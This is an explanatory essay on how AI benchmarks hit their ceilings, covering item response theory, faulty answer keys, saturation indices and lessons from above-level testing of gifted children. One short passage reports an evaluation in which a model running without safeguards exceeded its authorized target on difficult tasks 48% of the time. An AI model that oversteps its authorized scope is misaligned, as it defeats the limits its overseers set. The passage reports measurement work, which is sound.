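# Measuring frontier AI capability when every benchmark has hit its ceiling

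## What is a test ceiling, and how many AI benchmarks have reached one?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, marked in a fixed way, that researchers give to many AI systems to compare them. Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model answered correctly. Scores cannot pass 100%, and well before they get there, a test stops separating good models from better ones. Psychologists, who met this problem long before AI researchers did, named it the ceiling effect. Scores bunch at or near a test's maximum, so real differences between test-takers no longer show. AI researchers call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models, whether or not they score 100%.

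In 2026 the strongest models reach such ceilings even on tests designed to be very hard. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, one of these models, lists 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It also lists 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking skill. A later model could be far better at all three kinds of work and still gain at most two points on the FrontierMath tier, a tenth of a point on ARC-AGI-3 and nothing on ExploitBench.

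Tests also have floors. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open problems from the collection that grew out of Paul Erdős's work, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them (3%). The other four models resolved none, so the test can't distinguish between them, though they may differ a good deal in mathematical skill.

These scores all measure capability, which is what a system can do. Researchers also test propensity, which is what a system tends to do when it has a choice. OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures how often it goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. This test has also reached its limit, because no later model can improve on a rate of 0%.

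A raw score means little by itself, so makers of school and intelligence tests try them out on a norm group, a sample of people whose results are used to interpret other people's scores. For example, 31 right answers might translate to "better than 90% of nine-year-olds". Most AI benchmarks have no norm group. Some benchmark makers pay experts to take the test and publish the experts' average score. This gives one point of reference, but it doesn't help compare models that score above it.

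It also matters whether a score is meant to rank models or to measure how far apart they are. A ranking needs only the order of the scores, but measuring distance requires an interval scale, on which a unit has the same size everywhere, as a degree does on a thermometer. The percentage of correct answers is not an interval scale. A rise from 50% to 60% and a rise from 89% to 99% are both ten points, but the first cuts wrong answers by a fifth, while the second cuts them from eleven in every hundred to one.

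### Ability, difficulty and information

Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, gives a more exact account. It estimates test-takers' ability and items' difficulty together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the two-parameter version, a test-taker of ability θ (theta) answers an item correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

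Here b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a test-taker succeeds half the time, and a is its discrimination, which is how steeply the success rate rises with ability near b.

A tester learns most from an item when the outcome is in doubt. If everyone in the room will get a question right, asking it is a waste of time. The formula for item information, which is how much an item narrows the estimate of ability for a test-taker at a given level, captures this:

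information = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) peaks at 0.25 when P is 0.5 and falls below 0.02 when P reaches 0.98. Information from separate items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information.

On a test of 100 items that all have a = 1 and b = 0, a test-taker at θ = 0 gets about 50 questions right. Each item contributes 0.25, the total is 25, and the standard error is 1/√25 = 0.2. A test-taker at θ = 4 has a P of about 0.982 and gets about 98 questions right. Each item then contributes only about 0.018, the total is about 1.8, and the standard error is about 0.75, almost four times as large.

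On this test, going from 50 right answers to 51 raises the estimate of θ by 0.04, but going from 98 to 99 raises it by 0.70. One lucky guess or badly worded question near the top therefore changes the estimate as much as seventeen questions do in the middle.

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to estimate θ, breaks down at a score of 100 out of 100. It picks the ability that makes the observed answers most probable, but the probability of a perfect score is P raised to the 100th power, which keeps rising towards certainty as ability increases. It is 16% at θ = 4, 51% at θ = 5 and 78% at θ = 6. A perfect score therefore has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate. It does give the tester a lower bound, because someone below about θ = 3.5 would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of getting every answer right. To get an actual number, the tester has to assume in advance how ability is spread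 through the population, and above the bound the estimate depends mostly on that assumption.

A better set of 100 items could only partly avoid this, as the next table shows. It gives the standard error for three versions of the test: the one above, one with sharper items (a = 2), and one with difficulties spread evenly from −4 to 4.

| Ability θ | Expected score on the original test | Original test (a = 1, b = 0) | Sharper items (a = 2, b = 0) | Spread difficulties (a = 1) |
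|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.75 | 2.7 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 2.0 | 20 | 0.82 |

Sharper items double the test's precision in the middle of the ability range but greatly reduce it at the top, because strong test-takers sooner run out of questions they might get wrong. Spreading the difficulties loses some precision in the middle and adds a good deal at θ = 4. Beyond the hardest item, all three versions of the test lose precision, and adding easy items barely helps. Testers need harder items, and then a way to put the easy and hard tests on one scale, which is a separate problem.

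θ behaves as an interval scale only because the model assumes curves of one particular shape. A statistician could stretch the top of the scale, reshape the curves to match, and fit the same answers equally well.

The model also assumes that an item is equally hard for everyone of the same ability. Differential item functioning occurs when this assumption fails and an item is harder for one group than for another of the same overall ability. For example, a question about a blurred photograph might be harder for language models than for people of the same overall ability.

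### Ceilings below 100%

Now suppose that three of the 100 answer keys are wrong. A flawless test-taker scores 97, the same as someone who makes three mistakes on a test with correct keys. The real ceiling is therefore 97%, and a higher score is a reason for suspicion. A model that scores 99 must have matched at least two of the wrong keys, either by luck or because the answer key was in its training data.

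Faulty questions do more harm as models improve. Three of them make up 6% of a model's errors when it misses 50 questions, and 75% when it misses four.

Such faults appear in MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test of academic subjects that was for years the standard exam for language models. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes an MMLU question on logical fallacies in which options C and D name the same fallacy, but the answer key marks only one as correct. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) re-annotated part of the test by hand and found enough errors to warrant a corrected subset, MMLU-Redux.

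More errors in MMLU's answer key turned up in December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 5,406 of the benchmark's questions to twelve models from three companies. On 69 questions, all twelve models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. The researchers could settle 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in every one. Unanimous disagreement is a strong sign of a faulty key, but it misses many errors. It flagged only 34 of the 85 keys in the sample that MMLU-Redux had already corrected. Those 85 and the 29 newly found errors make at least 114 faulty keys, or 2.1% of the questions, so a model that scores 98% on this set may already be answering every correctly keyed question right.

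Medical exams show the same pattern at the level of individual questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) ran twelve models through 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks. All twelve answered 1,448 of them (47%) correctly, so nearly half the questions don't distinguish between these models. All twelve missed 107, and on 94 of those, at least eight models gave the same "wrong" answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then audited the answer keys and judged 65 of the 107 wrong, outdated or ambiguous. It found the same problems in 60 of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed, and those 445 determine which model ranks first. No clinicians checked these verdicts, and models that learned from overlapping web pages can share a mistake, so the 65 is an estimate. In the MMLU study, where people did check, the models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 settled cases.

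Building harder tests can make labeling errors more common, because the usual method is to collect items that current models fail. This selects for mislabeled items, since even a correct answer to one is marked wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined image benchmarks built this way and found that about 40% of the labels in ImageNet-Hard were wrong. Accepting AI judges' corrected labels as well as the originals raised the best model's accuracy from 42.5% to 53.0%.

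The most thorough audit is of physics benchmarks. Physicists found frontier models very capable in daily work, yet the models' benchmark scores stayed low. To investigate, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked faculty and graduate students to review questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks. The reviewers attributed each apparent failure to the model, to an automatic grader that had rejected a right answer, or to a defective question or reference solution. On the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises, the grader or the benchmark was at fault in 148 of 152 reviewed failures, and the model in the other four. In one case the reference gave the tension in a rope as √6P/18, and the grader gave zero to the model's equivalent answer, P/(3√6).

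The three benchmarks that experts wrote from scratch moved a great deal too:

| Benchmark | Questions before → after | GPT-5.6-Sol | Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter) | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| CritPt (research-style problems) | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 28.6% → 78.2% | 17.7% → 54.6% |

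These three rises are not equally good evidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, 47.3% of 202 questions is about 96 right answers and 78.7% of 116 is about 91, so the score rose because there were fewer questions. The reviewers also checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, so flawed questions that it happened to pass stayed in. The rise on CMT-Benchmark is more convincing, since the experts kept 49 of 50 questions and repaired 29 of them. On CritPt, GPT-5.6-Sol already reached 82.6% on the 56 reviewed problems before any questions were changed. Most of the difference there came from the marking, though Ansari and colleagues had to derive their own reference solutions because the official ones are not public.

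The corrections raised the scores and also changed the gaps between models. On CritPt, the gap between GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro grew from 15 points to 33. Bad marking had narrowed the gap as a ceiling does, but at scores too low to suggest one. Bad marking can also create a false gap. On PHYBench, another of the six, Gemini led GPT-5.6-Sol by 20 points before the audit, and afterwards both scored 90%.

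Language tasks also reach a ceiling. One old task is deciding which sense of a word a sentence uses. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) found that once systems score above 90% on this task, errors in the test labels determine how they rank.

### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues made the broadest count so far in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). They listed the 190 benchmarks in 61 reports by model developers from January 2022 to November 2025, and added a few from highly cited papers and targeted searches. They then narrowed the list to 60 text-only benchmarks with usable leaderboards, and 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties.

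Under one definition, a benchmark is saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and are approaching the highest score achievable in practice. The definition excludes human performance because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and models that have all passed the human level may still differ measurably from one another.

The paper's saturation index compares the spread of the top five models' scores with the measurement error. For a score s (as a fraction) on a test with n questions, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n′), where n′ is an adjusted number of questions. Combining the standard errors for the first and fifth models gives the standard error of the difference between their scores. Dividing the actual difference by that error gives a ratio R, and the index is exp(−R²). The index is 1 when the top five scores are identical and falls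 toward 0 as their spread grows relative to the error. The paper labels values from 0.7 "high" and from 0.9 "very high".

On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, for example, the five leading models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. The error of the difference is 3.4 points, R is 0.30, and the index is 0.92.

By this measure 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. These counts depend heavily on the choice of n′, the adjusted number of questions. It is the square root of the real number, so the 500 problems of MATH-500 count as about 22. Akhtar and colleagues make this adjustment because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and without it the largest would look unsaturated just because of their size. But it makes the errors several times larger than ordinary sampling theory would. The last column below gives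 the results with every question counted.

| Benchmark | Questions | Spread of top five | R | Index | Index with every question counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.51 | 0.77 | under 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.78 | 0.55 | under 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 1.23 | 0.22 | under 0.001 |

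The order of the benchmarks hardly changes, but many of their labels do. The paper's own checks show the same pattern. Across alternative settings, the rankings correlate at about 0.9, but only 18% to 48% of benchmarks keep their label. The index is therefore fairly good at showing which benchmarks are closer to their ceilings than others, but "about half" is only a rough estimate of how many have reached them. That estimate is also based on the models of 2025, and several tests that still had room then have since reached their ceilings.

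Age and size were the most consistent predictors of whether a benchmark was saturated. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend is not statistically significant on its own, but age remained a predictor in a joint model of all the factors. Akhtar and colleagues suspect the cause is repeated optimization against a fixed target. Older benchmarks may also be saturated more often simply because their makers set the difficulty for the models of their day. Larger tests were less saturated, but this partly follows from the formula, because the index uses the standard error, which depends on the number of questions.

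The finding that drew most attention is that private test sets, whose questions or answers the makers keep secret, were about as saturated as public ones. But the comparison covered 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones, and four cases can reveal only a very large effect. A private test can still be too easy, but its secrecy is also meant to stop developers from training on the answers. For that reason, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models and publishes a composite index, has based 60% of its index on private test sets or held-out answers since October 2026.

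Benchmarks written or curated by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. ARC-AGI (puzzles with colored grids) and BIG-Bench Hard (a selection of difficult reasoning tasks) remained unsaturated despite long exposure. The crowdsourced benchmarks were older on the whole, which makes the comparison less reliable, but expert involvement is the only design choice with some evidence of a benefit. Benchmarks with open-ended questions lasted no longer than multiple-choice ones. Multilingual benchmarks appeared more resistant only because they were on average 16 months younger.

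### Stagnation

Leading models can also be statistically alike while scoring far below the ceiling, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. LiveBench, whose makers refresh its questions regularly to keep them out of training data, has the highest index in the table above, but its leading models scored about 79%. The index measures only the spread in scores, so it cannot distinguish stagnation from saturation, and the count of 29 includes both.

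A saturated test needs replacing, but a stagnant one may become useful again. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), presenting *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, said this happened with the first version of ARC-AGI, where models clustered at a low level until a new kind of system scored higher.

Some plateaus may be permanent. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that each task has a reliability ceiling, equal to the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt can resolve. The share is 100% for a formal proof, because the problem statement settles what counts as correct. It is lower for a short story, since readers want different things and the prompt does not say which. Scaling cannot supply information that the input lacks. When Majumdar applied the saturation index by type of task, the results fit this argument. Saturated mathematics benchmarks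 all had near-perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks, and ambiguous question-answering sets such as Natural Questions, had flattened out well below that level.

The same pattern can have other causes. CritPt has definite answers, and models seemed stuck at a third on it until the audit put the best of them at 87.5%. A limit of the models, a limit of the task and a fault in the marking look much the same on a leaderboard, so somebody has to read the failed answers to tell which it is.

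### From MMLU to Humanity's Last Exam

When models reach a benchmark's ceiling, researchers usually release a harder benchmark with a similar name. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU, a set of four-option questions in 57 subjects, in 2020. GPT-3, the leading language model that year, answered about 44% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. By March 2023, GPT-4 had reached 86%, and part of the remaining gap was already due to errors in the answer key.

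MMLU-Pro followed in 2024. It raised the number of answer options from four to ten, which cut the expected score from random guessing to 10%, and added questions that need more reasoning. Scores fell, leaving room for the leading models to differ again for a while.

Humanity's Last Exam came out in January 2025 with about 3,000 questions from specialists in many fields. Its makers accepted only questions that the leading models of the time had failed, so those models scored below 10%. Later that year they removed faulty questions and cut the set to its final 2,500. In the leaderboard data of *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, the top five models were still spread across 11.4 points, the widest spread among the paper's worked examples. Selecting questions that models fail can also let in faulty ones, and the audit retained 116 of 202 physics questions.

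In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its index as saturated. In October it replaced Humanity's Last Exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined version of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam under "Legacy Evaluations". MMLU-Pro came four years after MMLU, while Humanity's Last Exam was removed from the index less than two years after its publication.

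The first big releases after the change came in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on HLE-Diamond and GPT-6.2 Astra second, but the ranking doesn't show how far apart the two models are.

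## How did psychologists measure children who had topped out every test for their age?

Schools usually test children with questions written for their own age, and a few children in every hundred reach the ceiling. For these children, psychologists used above-level tests, which are designed for and normed on an older or more advanced group. Shoplik (2016), in *The Best-Kept Secret in Gifted Education*, compares testing them at their own age level to measuring a 40-inch child with a 36-inch yardstick. A harder test is the obvious solution, provided that it measures the same thing in younger children as in older ones.

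### From Hollingworth to the talent searches

Leta Hollingworth, a psychologist at Columbia University, was among the first to give exceptional children tests meant for older people. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Leta Stetter Hollingworth*, she began her study of children with very high IQs in 1916, and her husband completed it for publication in 1942 as *Children Above 180 IQ*. (Scores that high depend on extended norms, which are a separate problem.)

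The method spread much later, through Julian Stanley of Johns Hopkins University, who had worked mostly on measurement and statistics. Stanley recounts in Benbow and Lubinski's *Intellectual Talent* (1996), a collection of studies in his honor, that a computer science instructor noticed an eighth grader, Joseph Bates, in a summer program at the university in 1968. The following January, Stanley gave Bates, then thirteen, the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), the American college entrance exam. Its mathematical and verbal parts are each scored from 200 to 800. Bates was already taking college courses, so Stanley reasoned that he could take college-level tests too. Bates's scores were "startlingly high". No high school would let him take mainly advanced courses, so he enrolled at Johns Hopkins, and at seventeen he had a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science.

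A second boy did equally well, and in September 1971 Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) with a five-year grant of $266,100. Its first talent search, in March 1972, tested 450 seventh and eighth graders from the top 5% of ability around Baltimore. In later searches, children who reached about the 97th percentile on an ordinary test for their grade could take the SAT, usually at twelve or thirteen. By the mid-1990s, between 140,000 and 200,000 students a year were doing so. *Above-Level Testing in K-12 Schools* (2025) describes the method as well established after fifty years of university searches, and examines what ordinary schools can take from it.

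The Jack Kent Cooke Foundation's *Above-Level Testing is an Important Tool for Assessing the Educational Needs* (2018) illustrates the benefit with three students, Amy, Brenda and Carla. All three score close to the top percentile in both mathematics and verbal skills on a grade-level test, so a teacher would have no reason to treat them differently, but their SAT scores are far apart.

Stanley's cut-offs illustrate how large a difference a grade-level test can fail to measure. A score of 500 on the mathematical part of the SAT before age thirteen puts a child in at least the top 1% of that age group, and about one child in ten thousand reaches 700. Both children would be at the 99th percentile on a grade-level test, though the second score is about a hundred times as rare.

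### Five reasons for using a harder test

Russell Warne's 2012 review of above-level testing discusses five reasons for the practice: a higher ceiling, more variable scores, better reliability, sounder interpretation and less regression toward the mean. The evidence for these reasons is uneven, and some follow from others.

The higher ceiling is the safest of the five, since it is nearly true by definition. But a child can reach the higher ceiling too. Arnold Ross, who ran a summer mathematics program at Ohio State University, describes a boy who scored 800, the maximum, on the mathematical part of the SAT at twelve, so that test was also too easy for him.

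There is also good evidence that the scores vary more. Camilla Benbow and Leroy Wolins, in Benbow and Lubinski's collection, report that gifted seventh graders' scores on the mathematical part are distributed much like those of high school students. On the form they studied, 40% of the seventh-grade boys and 33% of the girls answered the average question correctly. If questions discriminate equally well, one that a child has a 40% chance of getting right gives about twelve times as much information as one that the child has a 98% chance of getting right.

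A spread in scores is not enough to show that a test measures real differences, however, because children who guessed every answer would also get different scores. A better measure is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between test-takers rather than chance. Suppose a group of gifted children averages θ = 4 on the ability scale, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 100-item test with every item's difficulty at zero has a standard error of 0.75 at that level. Real differences contribute a variance of 0.25 and chance contributes 0.56, so the reliability is 0.25/0.81, or about 0.31. Setting every item's difficulty to 4 cuts the standard error to 0.2 and raises the reliability to about 0.86.

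Real tests mix easy and hard questions, so the gain will usually be smaller. Benbow and Wolins conclude that the SAT measures seventh graders and high school students with comparable precision, but their evidence, how difficult each group found the items, is only indirect. LeBeau points out in *Differentiating Among High-Achieving Learners* that scoring answers with item response theory can also separate high-achieving children further than counting right answers does.

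Less regression toward the mean is largely a result of higher reliability, so it shouldn't be counted as a separate argument. A child with a very high score has probably had some good luck, which won't repeat on a second test. *Regression to the Mean in Pre–Post Testing* shows that, in a simple model where nobody's ability changes, the slope of the change in score on the first score is ρ − 1, where ρ is the correlation between the two testings. A child who scores ten points above the group's average on the first test will on average be only about three points above it on the second if the reliability is 0.31, but between eight and nine points above it if the reliability is 0.86.

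The talent searches also keep part of the old problem, because children still have to qualify for the SAT through a grade-level test. A child who falls just short of the 97th percentile because of two careless mistakes doesn't get to take the SAT.

Interpretation is the most disputed of the five. A 99th-percentile rank compares a child only with others of the same age, while an SAT score also compares the child with students about to enter college. The comparison with older students can help a school decide what to teach the child next. Joyce VanTassel-Baska, another contributor to the collection, matches score ranges to programs, from honors-level classes for scores of 200–390 to mentorships and early college admission for scores of 600–800. Matching programs to scores this way makes sense only if a 600 means much the same at twelve as at seventeen, which depends on the test items.

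### Do the items work alike for younger test-takers?

Benbow and Wolins compared answers to 59 questions from the mathematical part of the January 1981 SAT. The two age groups included more than 16,000 students:

| Group | Students | Average share answering an item correctly | Average share leaving an item blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school boys | 3,694 | 51% | 6% |
| High school girls | 3,657 | 42% | 8% |
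| Seventh-grade boys | 4,341 | 40% | 12% |
| Seventh-grade girls | 4,538 | 33% | 14% |

Largely the same questions were hard for each group. Item difficulty correlated at 0.95 between seventh graders and high school students of the same sex, and at 0.98 or 0.99 between boys and girls of the same age. Benbow and Wolins took this as support for using the test with younger children.

Groups can differ on individual questions despite a correlation of 0.95, because when some questions are very easy and others very hard, as they were here, most groups will roughly agree on the order. A better guide is how much the older students' advantage changed from question to question. In the analysis of variance, the component for that change was 0.0248, almost as large as the component for age itself (0.0279). For sex, the corresponding figures were 0.0044 and 0.0235. Nine of the 59 questions were easier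 for the seventh graders. The test therefore showed considerable differential item functioning by age, though not enough to change the general order of difficulty.

Comparing items can identify a question that is unusually hard for younger children. But if lessons they haven't had yet would have made every question somewhat easier, no single question stands out, and the whole gap looks like a difference in ability. Researchers need a separate measure of ability to detect this effect.

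Warne, Doty and colleagues (2016), in *Above-Level Test Item Functioning Across Examinee Age Groups*, noted that little research existed on how test items written for older students work for younger ones, although professional standards require such evidence when a test is given to a new population. In their first study, on the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, item difficulty for gifted middle schoolers correlated highly with item difficulty for older students. Their second study compared gifted middle schoolers with high school students of similar ability, as measured by a separate intelligence test. The high school students finished the SAT mathematics questions faster and were more familiar with the content. The researchers concluded that items generally work similarly for both groups, but that a local curriculum or a child's own schooling can make some work differently.

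Stanley saw this lack of schooling as an advantage. A seventeen-year-old may solve an algebra problem by applying a method from class. Most of the seventh graders had never studied algebra, so they had to work out a method. Stanley and Benbow therefore argued that the SAT is more of a reasoning test for a gifted twelve-year-old than for the students it was designed for. The nine questions that were easier for seventh graders fit this argument, since they seemed to need abstract reasoning more than advanced knowledge. However, Benbow and Wolins did not analyze the content of these questions exhaustively.

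Lola Minor and Benbow tested the idea with factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying abilities behind many scores. They sorted the same 59 questions into small sets on arithmetic, algebra, geometry and miscellaneous topics, and fitted three factors, one for each main subject. Among high school students, the factors correlated at 0.91 to 0.97, so the three subjects behaved almost like a single ability. Among seventh graders, the correlations were 0.84 to 0.92, and the children seemed to rely more on arithmetic. Minor and Benbow described the two age groups as similar in structure but not in quantity, and advised against interpreting seventh graders' scores in the same way as high school students' scores.

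They also read the result as support for Stanley's view, but the support is weak because a factor analysis does not show how a child reached an answer. If some of the children had picked up a little algebra at home and others had not, their scores in different subjects would also correlate less strongly. The analysis does show that two people can reach the same total in different ways, so a 600 at twelve is not quite the same as a 600 at seventeen.

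### Did the differences at the top matter later?

A test can give children a wide range of scores without measuring anything important. Some educators and psychologists suspected that extra ability made no difference beyond a certain point. If they were right, distinguishing among children in the top 1% would be pointless. SMPY could check this because it planned to follow about 5,000 participants for fifty years.

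Benbow tracked children in the top 1% of mathematical ability from age thirteen to twenty-three, and compared the top quarter of them with the bottom quarter. On continuous outcomes, mainly achievement in mathematics and science, the top quarter was ahead by an average of 0.80 standard deviations. If these outcomes were roughly normally distributed, a typical member of the top quarter did better than about 79% of the bottom quarter. On categorical outcomes, the average effect size was 0.46. If this is Cohen's h, a common measure for comparing two proportions, it corresponds to a difference such as 72% against 50%.

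Both differences were larger than those between boys and girls on the same outcomes (0.57 and 0.34). But comparing only the top and bottom quarters leaves out the middle half of the group, which makes the relationship look stronger than it is across the whole group. If we again assume normality, a gap of 0.80 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3, so the SAT score would account for roughly a tenth of the variation in what these young people achieved.

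Later follow-ups looked at adult careers, including doctorates, patents and publications. Here too, according to the Jack Kent Cooke Foundation's summary, higher scores went with greater accomplishments, even within the top 1%.

The first of two serious objections to attributing these results to ability is self-selection. The children and their parents chose to take part, and families with money and information were more likely to. In the Midwest, only about 14% of the students identified by the search came from low socioeconomic backgrounds. Comparing participants with each other helps a little, because the bottom quarter also volunteered, but it doesn't remove the differences between their families.

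The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that high scorers also got more opportunities. SMPY existed to help these children as well as study them. It sent scores directly to the students, who could use them to ask their schools for faster courses, and the highest scorers qualified for the most help. Some of the later gap in achievement may therefore be due to the opportunities that came with a high score. To separate the effects of ability and opportunity, researchers would have had to withhold scores and courses from some of the children, which a project set up to help them was unlikely to do. The follow-ups are good evidence that the SAT identified children who would go on to achieve more, but weaker evidence about why they did.

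### Giving AI models exams written for experts

The talent searches depended on three conditions. First, a stronger group had already taken a harder test, so researchers could interpret a child's score from the start by comparing it with that group's scores. Second, the test items worked roughly the same way in both groups, so the comparison held for the children. Third, researchers could check the scores against something outside the test, such as later achievement. Without this outside check, the wider spread of scores might have been only a more precise measure of skill at taking the SAT.

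AI researchers have tried something similar whenever they have given models exams written for human experts. The analogy is least tested at the level of individual questions. To repeat Benbow and Wolins's analysis, researchers would need to know how often people get each question right, and most benchmarks come with at most an average expert score. There is reason to expect a worse match than Benbow and Wolins found, because a language model and a physician have much less in common than seventh graders and high school students do. Those students were separated by about five years of school, and even so the older group's advantage varied from question to question by almost as much as its average size.

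Stanley's argument suggests that a high score may overstate a model's reasoning. The gifted child had usually seen less of the material than the norm group, so a high score, if anything, understated the child's reasoning. A model has usually seen far more than any expert has, including textbooks, old exams and worked solutions. A question that takes a chemist an hour of thought may require little more than recall from a model that met a close variant in training. This advantage can extend across a whole exam, so comparing individual items won't necessarily reveal it. New questions keep a model from recalling exact copies, but it may still know the standard method for a type of problem.

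Researchers can get the outside criterion sooner for models than for children, because they can give a model real work the day after the test instead of waiting ten years. But they have few models to compare. A correlation of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.03 in a sample of 1,000 children and about 0.21 in a sample of 20 models, so researchers could easily miss the same relationship among models. Models from one company are also closely related, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

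Preparation can also distort scores. If some SMPY families had spent years drilling their children on SAT questions, the scores would have been less useful for predicting the children's futures. Similarly, developers can train models on tasks that resemble a benchmark, which may raise the score without making the model more useful. When a person passes a professional exam, the result is also indirect evidence of ordinary skills that the exam leaves out, such as noticing that a client has misunderstood the question. That inference is based on experience with earlier candidates and does not automatically extend to a model.

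For several years, evaluators could give AI models a harder test and compare them with a stronger group. When MMLU came out, human experts in each subject were still well ahead of GPT-3, so the exam could measure the model as the SAT had measured Joseph Bates. This still works in some fields. Even after the physicists' audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed nearly half of CritPt, so it had not reached the ceiling of a test written by specialists. The talent searches measured mathematical and verbal ability separately because a child who had reached the ceiling in one might be nowhere near it in the other. Whether a group stronger than the model exists likewise depends on the field.

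The method stops working in its original form where models have passed the best people. The boy who scored 800 at twelve still had university courses, graduate school and research ahead of him, with stronger people at each stage to set the questions and mark the answers. A model that outperforms the leading researchers in a field has no such group above it. People can still write harder questions, and those questions may rank models, but a score of 60% no longer corresponds to the level of any known person.

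The answer key also becomes less trustworthy. When a test-taker who knows more than the examiner disagrees with the key, the key may be wrong, as it was with the disputed MMLU answers.

Other models could serve as the norm group instead. A company could report that its new system beats 95% of those released in the past two years, much as a school reports that a child is at the 95th percentile for her age. This works as a ranking, but the norm group would change quickly. Next year's models may all be better than the current best, whereas next year's nine-year-olds will be much like this year's. The percentile would therefore need a date, and it still wouldn't show what the model can do.

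Unsolved problems don't require a stronger test-taker, because a correct solution is an achievement whoever finds it. But they make a coarse scale, because many models can score the same. Four of the five models on FrontierMath Erdős scored zero.

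## What goes wrong when scores are extended beyond the people a test was normed on?

When a test-taker outscores everyone in the norm group and nobody stronger is available for comparison, a tester can still estimate a score by tail extrapolation. The tester fits a curve to the ordinary scores, assumes it keeps the same shape beyond them, and reads the exceptional score off the part with no data. Intelligence testers have done this for about a century, so IQ scores offer a long record of what can go wrong.

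### Mental age divided by real age

Early IQs were ratios. A tester divided the child's mental age, the age at which an average child does equally well, by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. An eight-year-old who performs like an average ten-year-old has a ratio IQ of 125. The scores in Hollingworth's *Children Above 180 IQ* were ratio IQs.

A ratio IQ stays constant only if a child's lead in mental age grows in proportion to their actual age. A child who stays two years ahead has a ratio IQ of 150 at four, 125 at eight and 117 at twelve.

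A bigger problem is that average performance levels off around the end of adolescence. A ten-year-old needs a mental age of 20 to get an IQ of 200, but average twenty-year-olds do little better than average sixteen-year-olds, so the test can hardly distinguish those two mental ages. RIOT IQ (2025), a test vendor, says testers adapted the formula for adults by treating them all as sixteen. An adult with an IQ of 150 then had a mental age of 24, which didn't match average performance at 24 or any other age.

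Ratio IQs also mislead people about rarity. The Mega Society, a club for people at the one-in-a-million level, has debated whether to admit members on childhood scores. Its *High Range Tests* argues against doing so because ratio scores roughly follow a normal curve near 100 but not near 176, the score that would be one in a million if the curve held there. Houghton Mifflin Harcourt's *Stanford-Binet Intelligence Scales, Fifth Edition*, the publisher's bulletin on a newer test, reports a related problem with Form L-M, an older edition, whose scores rise faster than scores on the new one as they move away from 100.

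### Reading a score off the normal curve

Modern tests use deviation IQs. The tester ranks a child among others of the same age, then converts that rank to a score on a normal curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A child who does better than 97.7% of the age group gets 130, because 97.7% of the curve lies below 130.

Within the range of the norm group, the normal curve only relabels people's ranks. The mathematician Richard Hamming, quoted in *Experts Weigh In* (2021), called the definition of IQ "as circular as you could wish" because test-makers calibrate the scores to be normally distributed. In his 1925 paper *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests*, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone stated as an assumption that ability is normally distributed at each age. His method could place a question on the scale only if some children of a given age got it right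 and others got it wrong.

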